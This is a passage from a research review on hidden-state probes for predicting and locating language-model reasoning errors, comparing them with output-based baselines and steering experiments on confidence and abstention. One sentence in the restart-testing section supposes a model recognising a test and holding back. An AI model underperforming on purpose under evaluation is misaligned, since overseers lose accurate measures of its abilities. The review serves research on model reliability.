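Kirin's study shows that the same kind of probe can look impressive or redundant, depending on what it is compared with. The study tested a model with 2.6 billion weights that runs its layers four times for each token. The probe used the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning about logic puzzles, before the model had stated an answer. It predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities, which is little better than guessing.

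Kirin then tried stronger baselines. On 1,164 new puzzles, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the puzzle predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. Adding the hidden states to this baseline raised AUROC by about 0.05, which could have been chance. Another language model, trained to judge the same 48 tokens as text, also did about as well as the probe. When several finished answers were available, their agreement could be used to decide which questions to decline, and adding the probe brought no measurable improvement.

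In other studies, probes do worse than methods based on outputs. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) tried to locate hallucinations within an answer. Linear probes had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57, and a more complex network using the same hidden states reached 0.64 at best. A method based on outputs scored 0.77 to 0.83, and adding the hidden states lowered this to 0.75 to 0.79. The classifier may have fit chance patterns in the thousands of noisy numbers that the hidden states added.

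The choice of measure can also change which method scores better. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a linear probe had an ECE of 0.141 before recalibration, slightly worse than the 0.130 for answer frequency. A small neural network reading the hidden states had a better ECE, 0.125, but a worse Brier score than the linear probe. Averaging the model's directly stated confidences gave an ECE of 0.221, clearly worse than either probe.

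These results are consistent with each other if most of the information about errors eventually reaches the outputs but stated confidence captures it poorly. In that case, a probe is most valuable when the alternative is a single stated confidence score. A probe also takes less compute than sampling because it needs only one answer, so it can be worth using even where ten samples would work just as well.

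### Hard questions or wrong answers?

Some of the AUROC of ADeLe's predictor came from telling hard tasks from easy ones. A probe can score well in the same way, without being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Xi and colleagues found that their probe relied largely on question difficulty. When they compared only right and wrong answers to the same question, AUROC was 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral, no better than counting how often each answer occurred. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score gave nearly the same accuracy as choosing the most common one. Kirin's probe did somewhat better on logic puzzles, where it scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs.

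Orgad and colleagues reported more striking results from sampling 30 answers to each question and having a probe choose one. On some kinds of trivia question, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points, which they took as evidence that a model can encode the right answer and still give a wrong one. The largest gains came on questions where the model had no preference for the right answer, including some where one wrong answer made up at least half the samples. Majority voting fails on that last group by definition, so comparing against it there favors any method that sometimes chooses a different answer. But the probe also improved overall accuracy on all three tasks tested.

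*Inside-Out* (2025) supports their interpretation. It measured how often a score ranks right answers above wrong ones to the same question, for three models and four kinds of fact. A probe beat every output-based score in all 12 combinations. Its average advantage was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, where P(True) came much closer to the probe. Some models therefore seem to contain factual knowledge that their outputs don't reveal, but the amount varies greatly.

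Probes would be most useful for the errors that sampling misses, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time, but the evidence here is discouraging. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise different patterns of error on trivia questions. AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that produced many different answers, which sampling already exposes, but 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept repeating one wrong answer.

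Ashok and May (2025) found a similar limit in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*. Before Llama 3.1 8B had written anything, their probes could often predict which option it would choose or whether it would decline to answer, but not whether its choice on a multiple-choice question would be wrong. When a model repeats a falsehood it learned from its training text, its hidden states may look much as they do when it recalls a fact.

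### Weights, labels and larger models

Most of these experiments used open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, though Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested models with up to 72 billion. Only the companies that develop the leading closed models can probe those models' hidden states.

A probe also needs labelled answers from the kind of work it will be used on. Ashok and May often needed fewer than 1,000 examples, but they were predicting a model's behaviour, which a computer can label automatically. Labelling answers as right or wrong requires an answer key or an expert. Kale's confidence predictors worked on new question sets within the same field but much less well in other fields. In Xi and colleagues' study, a probe trained on trivia still ranked answers usefully on competition mathematics, but its confidence levels were no longer reliable. A new model needs a new probe because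 its hidden states don't correspond to the old model's in any fixed way.

Xi and colleagues found a way for users to get some of a probe's benefit without access to the hidden states. They took Qwen3-14B's answers, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score, and trained the base version of the model on the result. On three sets of questions outside the training data, the average ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113. The developer needs the weights and labelled answers only for training, after which users need only the model's text.

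## Can these tests show where and why an answer went wrong?

A low confidence score can warn that an answer is wrong, but it doesn't show which reasoning step spoiled the answer or why. To detect a wrong answer, a tester needs only a signal that is related to accuracy. To find the step that spoiled it, the tester has to show that the model could still have succeeded before that step but not after it. To find the cause, the tester has to change something in the prompt or inside the network and see whether the answer changes.

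### Restarting the model partway through its reasoning

In one behavioural test, a tester keeps the first part of a chain of thought and has the model write many new endings. The share of endings that reach the right answer estimates the model's chance of success from that point.

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) applied it to two Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Each model made about four attempts at each of 35,854 hard mathematics problems. The smaller model got 20% of its attempts wrong, and the larger one 17%. The researchers divided each wrong attempt into steps of at least 400 tokens. They then restarted the model from the problem alone, after the first two steps, and after every two steps from there, usually eight times from each point.

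In the made-up example below, the model has to find the smallest value of x² − 6x + 14, which is 5.

| Step | What the model writes | Right answers in 8 restarts | Best rate from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | Plans to complete the square | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Guesses that the smallest value is at x = 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Drops the guess and returns to its plan | 4 | 0.50 |
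| 4 | Writes (x − 3)² − 5 instead of (x − 3)² + 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Answers −5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the highest success rate at that step or any later one. All eight restarts from the end of step 2 failed, but the original attempt recovered at step 3, so step 2 didn't make a correct answer impossible. Eight failures are weak evidence by themselves, because a model with a 10% chance of success would fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. The highest rate falls to 0 at step 4, which contains the sign error.

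Subhnil and colleagues consider an attempt lost once the best rate is 0.1 or lower. The point at which this happens gives three types of failure:

- In a capability gap, the best rate is 0.1 or lower from the start. These made up 56% of the smaller model's wrong attempts and 53% of the larger one's.
- In a single-step failure, the best rate falls to 0.1 or lower partway through, as in the example. These made up 39% and 38%.
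- In a near miss, the best rate never falls that low, so the model could have succeeded even from the last point tested. These made up 5% and 9%.

The labels depend on how the researchers ran the restarts. Each restart could use at most 4,096 tokens, while the original attempts could use about 16,000, so some apparent capability gaps may be problems that the model could solve with more tokens. The labels are also noisy. A second set, with half as many restarts from each point, identified 815 single-step failures that the main set also covered, and 84 of them had a different type in the main set. Interpreting restarts, like other behavioural tests, requires assuming that the model is trying to succeed and behaving as it does in normal use. If it recognised the test and held back, a problem it could solve might look like a capability gap.

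The method is also expensive. An attempt with 20 steps has 12 restart points, which means 96 new endings.

### Other ways to sort failures

Checking each step for false statements takes less work, but it often finds nothing. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that only 32.9% of one model's failures contained a false equation that a checker could locate. In about half of those, the false equation was in the first step, so at most 16% of the failures had a correct beginning that a repair could keep. Telling the model what kind of error it had made raised the success rate of a second attempt from 15.1% to only 18.5%.

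The text can still show different patterns of failure. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) examined logic problems in which a model had to decide whether a solution existed. When one existed, failed attempts gradually narrowed into repeated checking. When none existed, the models tended to check possible solutions instead of looking for a contradiction. A warning based on these patterns worked before the model gave its final answer for some models but not others.

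*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by what would fix them. The study covered 1,423 cases in which a small model had failed a problem at least once. Retrying was enough in 43% of cases, and none of the methods tested worked in 20%. In the other 37%, retrying succeeded at most half the time, but another method did better. Most of these methods mixed the model's token probabilities with those of the same model before post-training.

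The token probabilities in the failed attempts gave some indication of whether to retry. Retrying solved 65% of the problems in one group and 40% in another. But the researchers couldn't predict which method would work best on a particular problem. Their categories also don't separate near misses from single-step failures, since retrying can fix both.

### Which failures a probe misses

A probe that could identify the type of failure from the hidden states of a single attempt would need much less compute than restarts. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether each attempt's final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The probe's advantage was too large to be chance, but it was below 0.05, the minimum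 gain the researchers had decided in advance would count.

They then counted an error as missed if the probe gave the answer at least 50% confidence.

| Type of failure | Missed, 4 billion weights | Missed, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Single-step failure | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The probe missed most errors even though it was well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.014 and 0.024. At least four in five attempts were right, so its confidence seldom fell below 50%. A higher cut-off would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. The difference between error types matters more, because the probe was best at catching near misses, which another attempt could easily fix. Even after the researchers allowed for differences in difficulty, length and the best rate at the start, the probe was 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss the larger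 model's single-step failures than its near misses. For the smaller model, the difference was only 3.7 points.

This pattern depends on how the researchers trained the probe. For the larger model, the first probe gave a random single-step failure more confidence than a random near miss 76% of the time. A second probe, which read the same hidden states but learned from the success rates of the restarts, did so only 40% of the time. The two probes also differed in design, so the training target may not explain the whole reversal.

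A separate classifier could partly distinguish capability gaps from single-step failures. It used a more detailed description of the network's activity, with 40 to 64 times as many numbers as the hidden states. For the larger model, its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best method that didn't use the network's internal activity. The classifier works only after an attempt has failed, so it could help a developer decide whether to retry but couldn't warn a user.

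### Finding the step that spoiled the answer

Single-step failures tend to happen late, typically about 70% of the way through the smaller model's attempts and 75% through the larger one's. A simple rule can therefore guess the step from the number of steps alone:

predicted step = f × (number of steps − 1), rounded to a whole number

The researchers chose the f that worked best on other problems. With an f of 0.7, the rule would pick step 14 of a 21-step attempt.

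They compared this rule with a probe trained to find the step in the smaller model's attempts. On 2,289 new single-step failures, the rule came within two steps 46.9% of the time and the probe 46.3%. None of the probe's ten versions beat the rule. Averaging five versions gave a gain of 2.6 percentage points with one training setup and 1.7 points with another, though the smaller gain could have been chance. For the larger model, they tested only a different probe, which scored 42.9% compared with 50.3% for the rule.

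A better probe might still find the spoiling step. In about half the attempts, the data were misaligned, so the hidden states recorded for the last step came from an earlier one. The labels for the spoiling step were also noisy, which limits how well any method could score. Even so, these results are no reason to replace restarts with one of these probes.

### Detecting a planted error

Even a probe that detects an error almost perfectly may not predict whether the final answer will be wrong. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) showed this in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* with 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They replaced one of the model's earlier results with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10, and let the model continue. They tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion weights, one of them both with and without long reasoning.

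In all five cases, a linear probe distinguished contexts containing a planted error from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. It still scored above 0.91 on kinds of error absent from its training. But the same probe did no better than guessing at predicting which planted errors would make the final answer wrong (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53).

The second task was narrower than predicting wrong answers in general. A planted error counted as spoiling an answer only if the model got the problem right without it. Without planted errors, the models solved 23 to 31% of the problems, so most cases in the comparison group also had wrong answers. The researchers trained the probe only to detect planted errors, and a probe trained on final answers might have done better.

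In a further experiment, each model recalculated the step before the one where the probe gave a warning, and the new result replaced the old one. The share of attempts with planted errors where the probe gave a warning fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but the models' answers were no more accurate. The planted error was therefore not the main cause of most wrong answers. Behavioural tests can thus provide causal evidence too, as long as the suspected cause is in the text.

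### From a signal to a cause

To test whether something inside the network causes an error, researchers have to alter it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a chain of thought would end in a wrong answer. The probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 new mathematics problems. They then tried to use this signal to correct the model.

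Removing the probe's "error" direction from the hidden states while the model was writing changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points. Copying in hidden states from a successful attempt was worse. An equal blend of the original and copied states reduced the 3-billion-weight model's accuracy from 65% to 0% because its output became incoherent. The researchers conclude that the probe's signal indicates an error but doesn't cause it.

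One of the paper's results doesn't fit this conclusion. For the 7-billion-weight model, subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47% on problems that the model sometimes got right. The paper doesn't discuss this gain. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 15 problems, in which case the model got two more right, which could easily be chance. Failing to correct a model in these ways also doesn't prove that the signal has no effect, since the changes may have been too crude.

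### How a familiar name can lead to an invention

Researchers have had more success explaining why a model answers a question instead of replying "I don't know". In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced part of this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the network's activity down into features (patterns that tend to appear with a particular idea) and worked out which features strengthened or weakened others.

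One group of features pushes the model to reply that it can't answer. These features are active by default in conversations with a user, but another group suppresses them when a question mentions a familiar name. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball". When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologises and replies that it can't find a record of such an athlete.

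The researchers tested this account by altering the features. When they switched on the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. When they suppressed these features for Michael Jordan, its reply sometimes suggested uncertainty.

The same mechanism can misfire without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because the model recognised his name, although it couldn't recall his papers well enough to answer correctly. Once it had started to answer, it produced a plausible title. Suppressing these features strongly enough made it decline instead. In this case, the researchers could explain the confident false answer.

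The account is incomplete. Switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. The researchers also had to make changes much larger than the features' normal activity, and they studied only a few prompts in one model. *Do I Know This Entity?* independently supports the general idea. It found directions in the hidden states that reflect whether a model recognises an athlete or a film. Changing the states along these directions could make the model decline questions about things it knew, or invent facts about things it didn't.

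### Changing confidence to change what a model does

If internal confidence controls whether a model abstains, raising it should make the model answer more often. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this in Gemma 3 27B, using factual multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. The researchers took the average hidden states from 25 questions on which the model was confident and subtracted the average from 25 on which it was less confident. They then added or subtracted a small multiple of this difference while the model responded to 500 other questions.

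| Change to the hidden states | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| None | 28.2% | Not given |
| Towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

These figures imply that the model answered about 14% of all questions wrongly at the lowest confidence and about 43% at the highest. Its confidence therefore affected how many errors reached the user, but had little effect on accuracy among the answers it gave.

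The experiment is less direct than it seems. The researchers defined confidence as the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so their change to confidence was partly a change to the model's tendency to abstain. They estimate that about two thirds of the effect came from shifting probability between abstaining and answering, and about a quarter from changing how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

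Kumaran's study of stated confidence avoided part of this problem by measuring the hidden states before the model was told it could withdraw its answer. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe applied just after the answer had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later withdraw it. A probe trained to predict whether the answer was right had an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the hidden states. This helps explain confident errors, because the internal state that best predicts whether the model will keep an answer is only weakly related to whether the answer is right.

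To test for a causal effect, Kumaran compared hidden states from answers with high and low stated confidence, then removed the part of the difference that was shared with answer probability. Shifting the hidden states along the remaining direction toward low confidence made the model withdraw more answers. Shifting them toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model withdrew only about 15% of its answers to begin with. Kumaran couldn't run this test in Gemma 3, where the directions for stated confidence and answer probability were too similar to separate. Both causal experiments on abstention therefore come from a single family of models, and both used multiple-choice questions. It is unclear whether the results would hold for long written answers or other companies' models.

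In a related experiment, *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) looked for the parts of post-trained models that raise stated confidence, and found that altering only ten of them greatly improved calibration. These parts responded little to whether the answer was right, which suggests they add a general bias towards high confidence. The paper doesn't explain how the rest of the network produces its confidence.
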